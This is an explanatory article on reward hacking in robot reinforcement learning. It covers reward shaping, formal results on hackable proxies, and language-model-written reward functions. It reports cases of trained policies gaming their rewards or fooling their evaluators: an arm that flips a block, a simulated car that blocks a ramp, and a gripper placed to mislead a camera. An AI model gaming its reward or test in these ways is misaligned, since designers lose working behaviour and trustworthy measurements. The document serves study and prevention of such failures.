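# Reward hacking in robot learning and the checking of reward functions written by language models

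## How robots learn from a reward function

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high reward or score while failing the task the designer intended. It arises in reinforcement learning, a method that trains robots and other machines by trial and error. The reward function is code that gives the robot a number at each step of training, and training favours behaviour that increases the total. For most of the field's history, engineers wrote this code by hand. Since 2023, large language models have written much of it, enough that *A Survey of Robot-Learning Techniques* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) includes rewards written by language models in one of the field's six families of technique. Whoever writes it, a reward function captures only part of what a person wants from a robot, so somebody has to check both the code and the resulting behaviour.

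### The cube and the marker

A robot arm must pick up a small cube from a table, lift it to a green marker in the air above, and hold it there for two seconds. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares automated methods for writing rewards, uses a task like this to explain its terms. ManiSkill, a public collection of simulated manipulation tasks, includes a very similar task called PickCube.

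In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) describe the method as learning "how to map situations to actions" to maximise a numerical reward. The learner has to try actions to find out which ones to take. The state is the situation at a given moment. In PickCube, it consists of the angles and speeds of the arm's joints and the positions of the gripper, the cube and the marker. An action is the next command to the motors. *ManiSkill2* (2023), which documents an earlier version of the collection, lists several formats for actions. One uses eight numbers, seven to specify a small change for each of the arm's joints and one for the gripper. The policy is the learned rule that turns the state into an action, and it is now usually a neural network.

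An untrained policy moves the arm almost at random. The training algorithm runs the policy, collects the rewards, and adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. This takes a huge number of attempts, so most training happens in a simulator, a program that computes the physics of the scene and can run many copies at once. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) trained their ManiSkill policies for 50 million steps each, spread over 2,048 simulated copies of the scene. A single attempt is called an episode, which lasts fifty steps in PickCube. A rollout is a recorded run of a policy, either as a video or as a log of states and actions.

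Training doesn't maximise the reward of the next step alone. It maximises the discounted return, a sum in which later rewards count for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a number a little below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward fifty steps away counts for about 60% of an immediate one. The arm therefore still gains by spending ten steps reaching for a cube, even though it receives no reward until it lifts the cube.

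### Sparse and dense rewards

The simplest reward for the cube is 1 when the arm has done the task and 0 otherwise. This sparse reward is hard to misread, but learning from it is difficult because a randomly moving arm would have to find the cube, grip it, carry it to the right spot and stop there before getting any reward. Until then, every attempt scores 0, so the training algorithm has no basis for favoring one over another.

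Designers therefore add intermediate payments, a practice known as reward shaping, and the result is a dense reward. ManiSkill's source code for PickCube contains a typical one. At each step it pays

$$r = [1-\tanh(5d)] + g + g\,[1-\tanh(5m)] + p\,[1-\tanh(5v)]$$

where $d$ is the distance in metres from gripper to cube, $m$ is the distance from cube to marker, and $v$ is the overall speed of the joints. The switch $g$ is 1 while the gripper grasps the cube, and $p$ is 1 while the cube is within 2.5 cm of the marker. The function tanh climbs from 0 towards 1, so each bracket is worth 1 at zero distance (or zero speed) and fades as the number grows; at 20 cm it is worth 0.24. When the cube is within 2.5 cm of the marker and the arm is nearly still, the code replaces the whole sum with a flat 5. There is now something to gain from every small improvement: moving closer, gripping, carrying,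 slowing down.

Somebody has to choose the terms and weights in a reward like this. *FOCUS* (2026) has a hand-written reward for a similar lifting task, with a weight of 10 on reaching, 8 on grasping, 15 on lifting the cube above 4 cm and 16 on bringing it to the goal. The task itself does not determine those numbers. In the cube task from *MuJoCo Playground* (2025), a set of simulated robot environments, the dense terms add reward only when their sum exceeds its best value so far in the episode, so an arm that grips the cube and then stays still gets nothing more from them. *A Bird's-Eye View* describes the choice as a trade-off: a shaped reward is easier to optimise but more likely to bias the behaviour, while a plain success flag can match the designer's intent but be too sparse to train on.

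### Task, score and reward

Discussions of reward hacking go wrong when they confuse three things: the intended task, the training reward and the benchmark score. The intended task is what the designer wants done and how, whether or not anyone wrote it down. The training reward is the function that drives learning. The benchmark score, usually a success rate, is the benchmark's measure of the finished policy. *ManiSkill2* built the last two at different stages, defining the success test when creating a task and prototyping the shaped reward afterwards. That hand-written reward, shipped with the environment, is called the task's reference reward. A proxy reward is any reward that stands in for the intended task but captures only part of it, as nearly all rewards do in practice.

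A rough calculation with ManiSkill's formula shows how far the three can drift apart. Suppose the marker is 20 cm above the cube, the arm needs five steps to reach the cube (earning about half a point per step) and five more to carry it, and the remaining forty steps last two seconds. Leaving out the discount, four possible rollouts compare like this:

| What the arm does | Total reward | Success at any step | Success at the last step | Intended task |
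|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries the cube to the marker and holds it | about 215 | yes | yes | done |
| Holds the cube steadily, 3 cm from the marker's centre | about 129 | no | no | arguably done |
| Grips the cube and never lifts it | about 103 | no | no | not done |
| Stops at the marker for one step, then drops the cube | about 30 | yes | no | not done |

ManiSkill's reward function gives the most reward to the behaviour that people want, but it ranks the other behaviours oddly. An arm that never lifts the cube collects more than three times the reward of an arm that may pass the success test. The arm that misses the marker by half a centimetre more than allowed would satisfy most people watching it, but it scores zero on the success test and earns well under two thirds of the available reward.

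Whether the dropped cube counts as a success depends on when success is measured. ManiSkill's evaluation guide distinguishes success at any point in an episode from success at its final step, and notes that research on learning from demonstrations typically reports the first. Meta-World, another benchmark of manipulation tasks, also counts success at any point. Neither measure requires a two-second hold, and PickCube's test doesn't require a grasp. The code places the marker at a random height, from the cube's resting height up to about 30 cm above it. In roughly one episode in twelve, the marker is low enough that an arm could pass the test by pushing the cube along the table.

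Other papers define success differently for what sounds like the same task. *MOTIF* (2026) runs its experiments in ManiSkill and describes PickCube as solved once the cube is more than 2.5 cm above the table, with no mention of a marker. *MuJoCo Playground* defines success as a 17 cm lift in simulation, and on the real robot as a stable grasp followed by a lift of at least 10 cm. In *Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation* (2026), the simulated episode ends the moment the lift succeeds, so it doesn't test whether the arm could have kept hold of the cube. These definitions are all reasonable, but they are choices, and a 90% success rate means something different under each.

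### The reward design problem

If the best reward for training need not look like the measure of success, how should anyone choose it? Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave the question its standard form. They separated the reward, which drives learning, from a fitness function $F$, which the designer uses to judge the result. In the notation of *A Bird's-Eye View*:

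$$R^* \in \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\,[F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))]$$

Reading from the inside out: take a candidate reward $R$ from the set $\mathcal{R}$ of possible ones, run the learning procedure $\mathcal{A}$ in the environment $M$ until it yields a policy, and grade that policy with $F$. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over luck, since two training runs on the same reward can end differently. The best reward $R^*$ is the one whose policies get the highest average grade. For the cube, if $F$ is the rate of successful two-second holds, a policy that manages eight in ten gets 0.8. (Singh and colleagues originally applied $F$ to the agent's whole history of learning. Work on robots usually applies it to the finished policy.)

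The researchers simulated a creature on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for every step on which it was not hungry. Drinking did not add to fitness directly, but a thirsty creature could not eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning different values to the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not, and let creatures learn under each for 75,000 steps. Every reward function that outperformed the best one based only on fitness penalised thirst, even though thirst was not part of the fitness measure. The size of the penalty mattered a great deal. When the rewards favoured water too heavily, the creatures drank enough but ate too seldom.

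That experiment shows that reward shaping can train better behaviour than rewarding $F$ itself, but that if the shaped reward departs a little too far from $F$, the agent learns to pursue the intermediate step and neglects the goal. The researchers could find the right balance by searching, because they had 3,240 candidate rewards and an exact count of fitness.

Robot designers have no exact count like the one in the grid world, where $F$ was the goal by definition. Their $F$ is another piece of code, or a person's judgement, that stands in for the intended task. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, a system in which a language model writes the rewards, call $F$ the ground truth; on 20 of their 29 tasks it was a yes-or-no success test. Lee and colleagues show how much such a test can miss. They wanted a simulated humanoid to walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it gently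 to a target. A policy trained on one of Eureka's rewards threw the package to the target instead, and the benchmark counted this as a success. Lee and colleagues then used a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, to grade how well a policy's behaviour matches the written instruction. This is probably a better $F$ for that task, though it is still a proxy and makes errors of its own.

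The formula doesn't specify how to search for a reward function, and for a long time people did it by editing code by hand. Ma and colleagues cite a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by trial and error, and 89% called their rewards sub-optimal. A reward function is a short program that a simulator can test automatically, so it was natural to give the job to language models that write code.

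### What counts as reward hacking

Suppose the designer mistakenly makes the lifting term measure the height of the gripper instead of the height of the cube. Training produces an arm that raises its empty gripper to the marker and keeps it there. The return is high, but the cube hasn't moved. This is reward hacking, which some authors also call gaming. It requires no cunning, because the training algorithm has access only to the reward number and not to the intended task. Theorists also define reward hacking formally, by comparing how two reward functions rank policies.

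Much bad robot behaviour has causes other than reward hacking. An arm trained on the sparse reward may move about for millions of steps without ever touching the cube. It has failed to learn, and its return is correctly low. The remedy is more training or some reward shaping. A different fault is called goal misgeneralisation. If the reward is correct but the marker is in the same place in every training episode, the policy may learn to carry the cube to that place and keep doing so after the marker moves. The reward function correctly scores this behaviour low, so rewriting the function would not help. The training conditions have to change, and ManiSkill already samples a new marker position each episode.

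A practical way to tell these apart is to compare the return with a video of the robot. If both are bad, the policy hasn't learned. If both were good in training but turn bad in a new setting, the policy may have learned the wrong goal. A high return with a bad video suggests a problem with the reward function. The test isn't perfectly precise, because "high" has no fixed meaning. The arm that grips the cube and never lifts it gets almost half the return of a perfect hold, which could be called a half-learned task or a mild case of hacking. The first description seems fairer, because the intended behaviour gets a much higher return.

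The arm that pauses at the marker and drops the cube exploits the benchmark score, not the reward function. It earns little from ManiSkill's reward but passes a test that counts success at any step. Watching the training reward would not reveal the problem. A search that chose among reward functions by benchmark score would rate the one that trained this arm as highly as one that taught an arm to hold the cube properly.

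## Ways a robot's reward can diverge from the intended task

If a lifting reward measures the gripper instead of the cube, anyone who reads the line can see the mistake. Most documented cases are harder to spot, because each term looked reasonable to its author and the fault showed up only when training found a behaviour that nobody had pictured. The function may give reward repeatedly for an intermediate step, or measure something that usually accompanies the outcome instead of the outcome itself. It may also leave out a requirement or weight the terms badly. Even a correctly coded reward function can go wrong if a camera feeds it a misleading picture or the simulator gets the physics wrong. Engineers encountered these problems with hand-written rewards well before language models began to write them.

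### Intermediate rewards that never run out

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, wanted a simulated bicycle to stay upright and ride to a goal. They rewarded the learner for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The bicycle rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres, according to a passage quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. It gained reward on the half of each lap that brought it closer to the goal and lost none on the other half.

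Slides from Brown University (2024) give a different version, in which a bonus for balancing adds up until it exceeds the single reward for arriving. Another example in the slides is a soccer robot that gets a bonus for touching the ball and can earn more reward by touching it repeatedly than by scoring.

The same thing can happen with the cube. Suppose a designer pays 0.1 for every step the gripper spends near the cube and a single bonus of 5 for lifting it, after which the episode ends. With a discount of 0.99, an arm that hovers beside the cube indefinitely earns

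$$0.1 + 0.1(0.99) + 0.1(0.99)^2 + \dots = \frac{0.1}{1-0.99} = 10,$$

which is double the value of an immediate lift. The comparison comes out the same way one step at a time. Waiting one more step earns 0.1 and delays the bonus, which costs 1% of 5, or 0.05, so it always pays to wait. A time limit only changes the symptom. In an episode of fifty steps, the most profitable plan is to hover for 49 of them and lift on the last, for a return of about 6.9.

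The designer could raise the bonus above 10, but the safe value depends on the discount factor. At 0.999, hovering is worth 100. ManiSkill's PickCube instead gives its maximum reward of 5 on every step that the cube stays at the marker with the arm nearly still, so the arm gains nothing by delaying success.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that closes this loophole whatever the numbers. Assign each state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number that might rise as the gripper nears the cube. For a move from state $s$ to state $s'$, the shaping reward is

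$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

It pays for gaining potential and charges for losing it, so a bicycle that rides towards the goal and then away again has to give back what it earned. Adding up the discounted shaping rewards over a rollout of $T$ steps gives

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)] + [\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)] + \dots = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

The sum telescopes, meaning that every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, and so cancels. If the rollout never ends and the potential is bounded, the $\gamma^T$ term goes to zero and only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. A policy can't affect its starting state, so the shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount, and the best policy doesn't change.

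For the cube, the potential could be 10 when the gripper is beside the cube and 0 everywhere else, including after the episode ends. Moving next to the cube then gives a shaping reward of $0.99 \times 10 - 0 = 9.9$. Each step of hovering gives $0.99 \times 10 - 10 = -0.1$, and over an endless hover these discounted penalties exactly cancel the 9.9. If the arm instead lifts the cube on the next step, it receives the bonus of 5 and a shaping term of $-10$. Discounted by one step, their sum is $-4.95$, which brings the total reward for reaching and lifting to 4.95. The same lift would also be worth 4.95 without shaping. The arm therefore gets an early signal that reaching for the cube is progress, but no net reward for hovering beside it.

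The guarantee holds only if the potential depends on the state alone, the shaping term uses the same discount as the training, and the potential is zero when an episode ends. Time limits make the last condition easy to break. If the code cuts the episode off at fifty steps while the potential is still 10, a hovering arm keeps $0.99^{50} \times 10$, or about 6, and an arm that lifts the cube gets less than 5, so hovering is again rewarded more than lifting. To prevent this, either the code has to subtract the leftover potential from the reward at the cutoff, or the training algorithm has to treat the cutoff as an interruption and estimate the rewards that would have followed.

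*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows the converse, that any reward change without the potential form may make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment. The exceptions are multiplying the reward by a positive number and adding a constant. Ng and colleagues traced several known shaping bugs to rewards without the potential form, and showed how to build potentials from distances and subgoals. In 2022, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* extended their result to the full set of transformations that preserve optimal policies.

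Potential-based shaping preserves which policies are best under the underlying reward, even if that reward is wrong. If the underlying reward counts a bad behaviour as success, the shaped version does too. The guarantee also does not cover what a training run of limited length will find, since a badly chosen potential can lead the arm into a dead end that takes millions of steps to leave. Nor can this kind of shaping impose requirements such as smoothness. A designer who penalises jerky motion wants to change which policy is best, and the telescoping sum would cancel that change.

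### A measurement in place of the outcome

Popov and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to stack one Lego block on another. Part of the reward depended on the height of the block's underside, which rises when the arm lifts the block but also when the arm turns it over. The arm learned to flip the block instead of stacking it. The code measured the height correctly, but the designers had assumed that a high underside meant a lifted block, which is nearly always true when a person handles one.

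Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, deliberately produced a similar failure with simulated self-driving cars. A learned policy controlled a few of the cars on a motorway with an on-ramp, and a model of human driving controlled the rest. The designers wanted short commutes with little acceleration, but the proxy reward replaced commute time with average speed. Small policy networks trained on this proxy merged onto the motorway and slowed traffic a little, while larger ones stopped on the ramp and stayed there.

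A hypothetical example shows how stopping a car can increase a reward based on average speed. If ten cars all slow to 15 metres per second so that one of them can merge, the average is 15. If that car parks on the ramp instead and the other nine drive at 20, the average is 18. Higher average speed usually means shorter commutes, but a parked car lowers the average by only a limited amount, even though its passengers never arrive.

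### Missing requirements and wrong weights

PickCube's reward formula has no term for force, and it counts the arm's speed only once the cube is within 2.5 cm of the marker. Until then, the arm could swing wildly or press the cube hard into the table without directly losing reward. This breaks nothing in a simulator, but on a real robot it could damage the gears or the cube, or injure a bystander's hand. The person who asked for the cube would have assumed the arm should avoid this. The humanoid that threw a package it should have pushed gently is another example of this kind of gap between the reward and the intended task.

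Omitting a relevant feature from the reward tends to make a robot do worse on that feature, because its time and motion are limited and effort put into rewarded features takes away from unrewarded ones. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites a proof by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that optimising a proxy with some of the relevant features missing can drive the true reward arbitrarily low. The proof assumes that each feature has diminishing returns, and that each further gain in one feature requires giving up more of the others.

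Skalse and colleagues also give an example of how much a reward can leave out before it ranks a worse plan above a better one. A robot may clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each clean room at 1. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom never does this, though it gives some plans of different value the same score. A reward that counts only the attic ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, although the owner would rather have those two rooms clean.

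The same example works for weights. Suppose the reward is 1 for every room, while the owner values the attic at 1, the bedroom at 1.5 and the kitchen at 2. The weights are wrong but harmless, because any two rooms are still worth more to the owner than one. If the owner instead values the kitchen at 3, the reward still ranks the attic and bedroom together (2 points) above the kitchen alone (1 point), but the owner values them at 2.5 and the kitchen at 3. The error in the kitchen's weight has grown from 1 to 2, and it became harmful when it passed 1.5, the point at which the kitchen is worth as much to the owner as the other two rooms together.

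In driving, too, the effect of a badly chosen weight varies. Pan and colleagues tried one traffic reward that penalised acceleration too lightly and another that penalised lane changes too lightly, and only the second lowered the true reward. This difference would be hard to predict from the code, and robot rewards often contain five or ten such weights.

### A fooled observer

A simulator can give the reward function the exact position of every object. A real robot needs cameras or other sensors, and often a trained network to interpret their output, so the reward depends on how the scene looks. Skalse and colleagues cite an example from a 2017 OpenAI post by Amodei, Christiano and Ray, in which a robot's reward came from a model trained on people's judgements. Instead of grasping an object, the robot placed its gripper between the object and the camera, which looked much like grasping from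 that angle.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) includes a simpler version from an earlier collection of toy environments. A robot on a grid waters tomatoes, and its true reward depends on how many plants have water. The proxy also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear watered. A policy trained on that proxy scored 2.35 in true reward, compared with 5.86 for a reasonable policy the researchers supplied as a starting point.

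Rewriting a term in the code won't fix this kind of failure, because the code is responding correctly to misleading observations. A second camera would help in the gripper example. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey mostly about language models, lists camera-angle tricks among the ways robots and other embodied agents get around their evaluators. A VLM judge that grades robot videos can be fooled in the same way.

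### Errors in the simulator's physics

Half-Cheetah is a standard test in which a two-legged simulated robot earns reward for running forward. Skalse and colleagues mention an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2021) in which better optimisation led the robot to cartwheel instead of run. The cartwheels outperformed earlier results so much that they broke the simulator. In the Atari game Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded a plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Some policies triggered a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game clock kept running.

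In cases like these, the reward function may be exactly what the designer wanted, but the simulator is a proxy for the real world. Roboticists usually encounter this problem as a gap between simulation and reality, when a policy that works in simulation fails on a real robot.

A transition model gives the probabilities of the next state after each action. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls two transition models exploitable if one policy beats another under the first model but loses to it under the second. The paper proves that practically any two models are exploitable when policies can vary continuously. The exceptions are two models that rank all policies in the same order and models under which all policies are equally good. Even a slightly wrong simulator will therefore almost always rank some pair of policies in the wrong order.

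How badly it can do so depends on how far ahead the training looks. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the largest share of probability that the simulator puts on the wrong next states. The effective horizon is $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 steps at a discount of 0.99. The simulator cannot reverse two policies by more than $\varepsilon$ on both sides as long as that horizon is no longer than

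$$H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

With $\delta = 0.001$ and a discount of 0.99, the formula allows reversals of about 9 points, where the highest possible return is 100. With a discount of 0.9, it allows reversals of only about 0.09 points, where the highest possible return is 10. The bound is tight, meaning that some pairs of models reach it.

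The bound is hard to apply to a robot arm, because the theorem covers finite sets of states and actions, and $\delta$ doesn't depend on how close a wrong prediction is to the truth. If a deterministic simulator predicts that the cube will stop a millimetre from where it really stops, then in continuous space it puts all of its probability on the wrong state, and $\delta$ is 1. The useful part is probably the qualitative lesson that small errors in physics matter more over longer horizons.

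### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Could a designer avoid all this by choosing a proxy that is imperfect but safe? Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal answer. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ under the true reward and $J_2(\pi)$ for its expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

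If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and improving a policy's proxy reward can never make it worse at the task. Ties are allowed, so the cleaning reward that ignored the kitchen was unhackable as long as the robot had only eight plans to choose from.

The same reward fails once the policies it has to rank include ones that act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, on half of all days, and another always cleans only the kitchen. The reward that ignores the kitchen gives them 0.5 and 0, so it ranks the attic policy higher. The owner, who values all rooms equally, would give them 0.5 and 1 and rank the kitchen policy higher.

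The main theorem generalises this to any set of policies that contains an open region, meaning that the set includes some policy along with every small adjustment to its action probabilities. Two rewards can be unhackable on such a set only if they rank all its policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same value. (The paper's abstract mentions only the constant reward, but the theorem allows both cases.) Different rewards can rank policies identically because potential-based shaping, for example, changes a reward but shifts every policy's return by the same amount.

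A policy's expected return is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of each pair's reward times how often the policy visits it, with later visits discounted. Each reward function therefore defines a direction of improvement in the space of visit frequencies. If the true reward and the proxy define even slightly different directions, some small step raises the proxy return and lowers the true return, and such a step is always possible within an open region of that space.

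Restricting attention to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help, because both sets still contain open regions. With a finite list of policies, however, every true reward has at least one proxy that is unhackable without being equivalent or trivial. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a small correction, that the policies' visit frequencies must not all lie on one line, and shows that the guarantee does not carry over to simulators. For some finite lists, any two physics models that rank the policies differently put at least one pair in opposite orders, unless one of the models gives every policy the same value. A search that picks the best of sixteen finished policies does choose from a finite list, but the theorem guarantees only that some unhackable proxy exists. Each of the sixteen also came out of a training run that moved through a continuous space of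 policies.

Skalse and colleagues call their own definition of hackability arguably too strict. One pair of policies ranked in the wrong order makes a proxy hackable, though training may never come near that pair. The definition also treats a policy with a low proxy reward and a high true reward the same as the reverse, even though the first is usually harmless because training is unlikely to find it. The result means that almost no proxy a robot designer would write can be proven safe, but it doesn't show how often proxies fail. They advise treating training on a learned reward as a way to get a policy, which someone must then validate before using it.

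### More capable learners

In an early systematic study, Pan and colleagues ran experiments to find out when reward hacking appears. They wrote nine proxy rewards for four simulated environments, trained policy networks of different sizes on each, and graded the results with a true reward not used in training. The largest networks had a hundred to ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the environment.

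| Environment | What was wrong with the proxy | True reward fell | Sudden drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration penalty too small | no | no |
| Traffic | Lane-change penalty too small | yes | yes |
| Traffic | Speed in place of commute time | yes | yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | yes | yes |
| Epidemic policy | Health cost too small | no | no |
| Epidemic policy | Political cost missing | yes | yes |
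| Riverraid | Weight on smooth movement too small | no | no |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | no | no |
| Blood glucose | Health risk in place of treatment cost | yes | no |

True reward fell in five of the nine cases. Wrong weights did harm in one of four cases, while measuring something different from the goal did harm in three of four (counting the missing political cost, as the researchers do). Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits the cleaning example, in which a wrong weight made no difference until it passed a threshold.

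In four of the five cases, including the ramp-blocking car, the decline was abrupt. Up to some size, larger networks did a little better or a little worse, and then the proxy reward jumped while the true reward collapsed. Pan and colleagues call these changes phase transitions. A designer who tests small networks and extrapolates gets no warning of them. Increasing capability in ways other than network size can also do harm. In the traffic environment, finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed about the same. In Riverraid, larger networks did no harm, but longer training on the proxy, which gave too little weight to smoothness, eventually did.

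The researchers found strong positive correlations between proxy and true reward across rollouts in most cases, including some where hacking occurred, so the proxies weren't obviously bad. They also tested whether a program could flag the bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy. The best result on any task was 92% by one measure of accuracy, but each reported detector did little better than guessing on at least one task. On the epidemic task, one detector scored 45% on a scale where random guessing scores 50%.

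The choice of "true reward" is also open to question. In the glucose case, larger networks lowered patients' risk of dangerously low blood sugar by giving more insulin. At $0.32 a unit for insulin and $1,350 for an emergency visit, that treatment cost more overall, so the researchers counted it as a failure for a patient who can't afford it. Laidlaw and colleagues later reused the simulator with the roles reversed, with health as the true reward and a reward that favours cheap insulin as the proxy. Both choices are defensible, and the count of five out of nine depends on which ones researchers make.

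None of the nine environments contains a robot arm, and the networks date from before 2022. Wang and colleagues also link stronger optimisation to worse hacking, in much larger models. They attribute this to search pressure, which pushes a policy into regions where the proxy no longer tracks the goal. Their evidence comes mainly from language models, so the pattern is plausible for robots but less well tested.

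### Proxies that hold only near familiar behaviour

Laidlaw and colleagues base their definition of reward hacking on the observation that if a proxy strongly correlated with the true reward still fails, the correlation must break down somewhere. They start from a base policy, an ordinary way of behaving that the designer has in mind. A proxy $\tilde{R}$ is a correlated proxy if its correlation $r$ with the true reward $R$ is above zero over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy gets less true reward than the base policy.

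Average speed is a correlated proxy for the true reward under human driving, because human drivers rarely stop on ramps. Once a policy stops there, its behavior is outside the range where there was reason to trust the proxy. The correlation also depends heavily on the choice of base policy. In the same kind of merging task, Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation between average speed and the true reward, but they measured it across rollouts of the policies in training, not across human-like driving.

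The definition leads to a guarantee. Let $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ be the new policy's gain over the base policy in true reward and $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ its gain in proxy reward, each counted in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Let $\chi^2$ measure how far the new policy's visited states and actions differ from the base policy's. For any policy that stays within the states and actions the base policy sometimes visits,

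$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \;\ge\; \frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}.$$

The square root is a penalty for departing from the base policy's behaviour. Suppose $r$ is 0.8 and the policy has gained one standard deviation on the proxy. If $\chi^2$ is 1, the penalty is 0.6, and the true gain is at least half a standard deviation. If $\chi^2$ is 4, the penalty is 1.2 and the lower bound on the true gain is negative, so the policy may have got worse.

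Laidlaw and colleagues turned the charge into a penalty during training. They tested it on three of the environments from the earlier study, on the tomato robot, and on a language model. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs for the first four (higher is better):

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
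| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Policies trained on the proxy reward alone did much worse than the base policy in every task. With a penalty for reaching different states from the base policy, they did better than it in every task, though only slightly better in the epidemic task. A more common penalty, which compares the two policies' actions instead, brought essentially no improvement over the base policy in the epidemic and glucose tasks. Small differences in action can add up to very different states, as when a policy gives slightly too little insulin every five minutes. The same should be true of a robot arm, where a slight bias in each motor command can leave the gripper in a very different place.

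These results use the best penalty strength in each case, which the researchers identified by looking at the true reward. A designer who has only the proxy would have to estimate the right strength from a guess at $r$. The method also needs a decent base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) keeps this dependence. It uses the same definition and proves that, under its conditions, the best policy for a repaired reward does at least as well as a reference policy.

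Robots that learn from scratch often have no such policy to start from. If the base policy is an untrained arm that never lifts the cube, then a trained arm that hovers beside the cube forever is not reward hacking by this definition, because it does no worse than the base policy. The same behavior clearly counts as reward hacking if it is compared with a set of human demonstrations instead.

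## How a language model writes a reward function, and where errors enter

A language model usually writes a reward function from a sentence describing the task and some code describing the simulator. It returns a short Python function, which a training algorithm uses to train a policy. In many systems, the language model then receives the training statistics as text and revises the function, a cycle called the refinement loop. The language model works from variable names, comments and lists of numbers. It never controls the robot, and in the systems below it doesn't see the robot move.

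### Setting parameters for a controller

Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, gave the model little freedom. The researchers wrote the possible reward terms in advance, and the model chose which ones to use and what targets to set. The reward always has the form

$$R = -\sum_i w_i\, n_i\big(r_i(s,a,\psi_i)\big)$$

where $r_i$ is the gap between a current value and a desired one, $\psi_i$ is the desired value, $n_i$ is a function that is smallest when the gap is zero, and $w_i$ is a weight. To make a four-legged robot raise its body, for example, the gap is the body's height minus a target height, and the model supplies the target.

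The system calls GPT-4 twice. The first call fills in a template that describes the motion, with blanks for details such as body height, direction and which foot to lift. The second call turns that description into code that sets the parameters of the reward function. At every control step, a controller called MuJoCo MPC uses the simulator to plan a short sequence of actions with a high total reward, carries out the first action, and plans again. There is no policy to train, so a user can see the effect of a new reward almost immediately and correct it in words.

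Yu and colleagues designed 17 tasks, nine for a simulated four-legged robot and eight for a simulated arm with a dexterous hand. They generated ten responses per task and ran each response 50 times. The system could reliably do 90% of the tasks, against 50% for a baseline in which the model combined ready-made movement skills. Without the first call, the model asked to open a drawer often wrote a reward for the drawer being open but none for moving the hand to the handle. An open drawer still got the highest reward, but a controller that plans only a short way ahead had nothing to guide it to the handle, so the reward was in effect sparse even though the code looked dense.

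Fixed terms limit both what can go wrong and what a user can ask for. The terms couldn't change during a task, and the researchers gave "walk gracefully" as an example of an instruction that is hard to express in language.

### Dense code from a description of the environment

In *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), the model writes the whole reward function. An expert first describes the environment as a compact set of Python classes, which list the robot's parts, the objects, and the type of each variable. The prompt also contains the instruction, some mathematical functions and, in one version, a verified reward function for the most similar task in a library. The researchers removed the expert's reward function for the task itself from that library so the model couldn't copy it.

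The resulting function can use different formulas for different stages of a task, such as reaching and placing. An interpreter runs the code before training starts, and any error message goes back to the model for correction. This reduced the error rate from 10% to nearly zero. The check catches broken syntax and arrays of the wrong shape, but it doesn't catch a function that runs without errors and rewards the wrong thing.

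Policies trained on these generated rewards did about as well as, or better than, policies trained on the experts' rewards on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks from ManiSkill2 and Meta-World. In ManiSkill2's Pick Cube, the generated reward led to a higher success rate than the expert's. Xie and colleagues had tuned the training settings for the expert rewards, so the comparison, if anything, favoured the experts.

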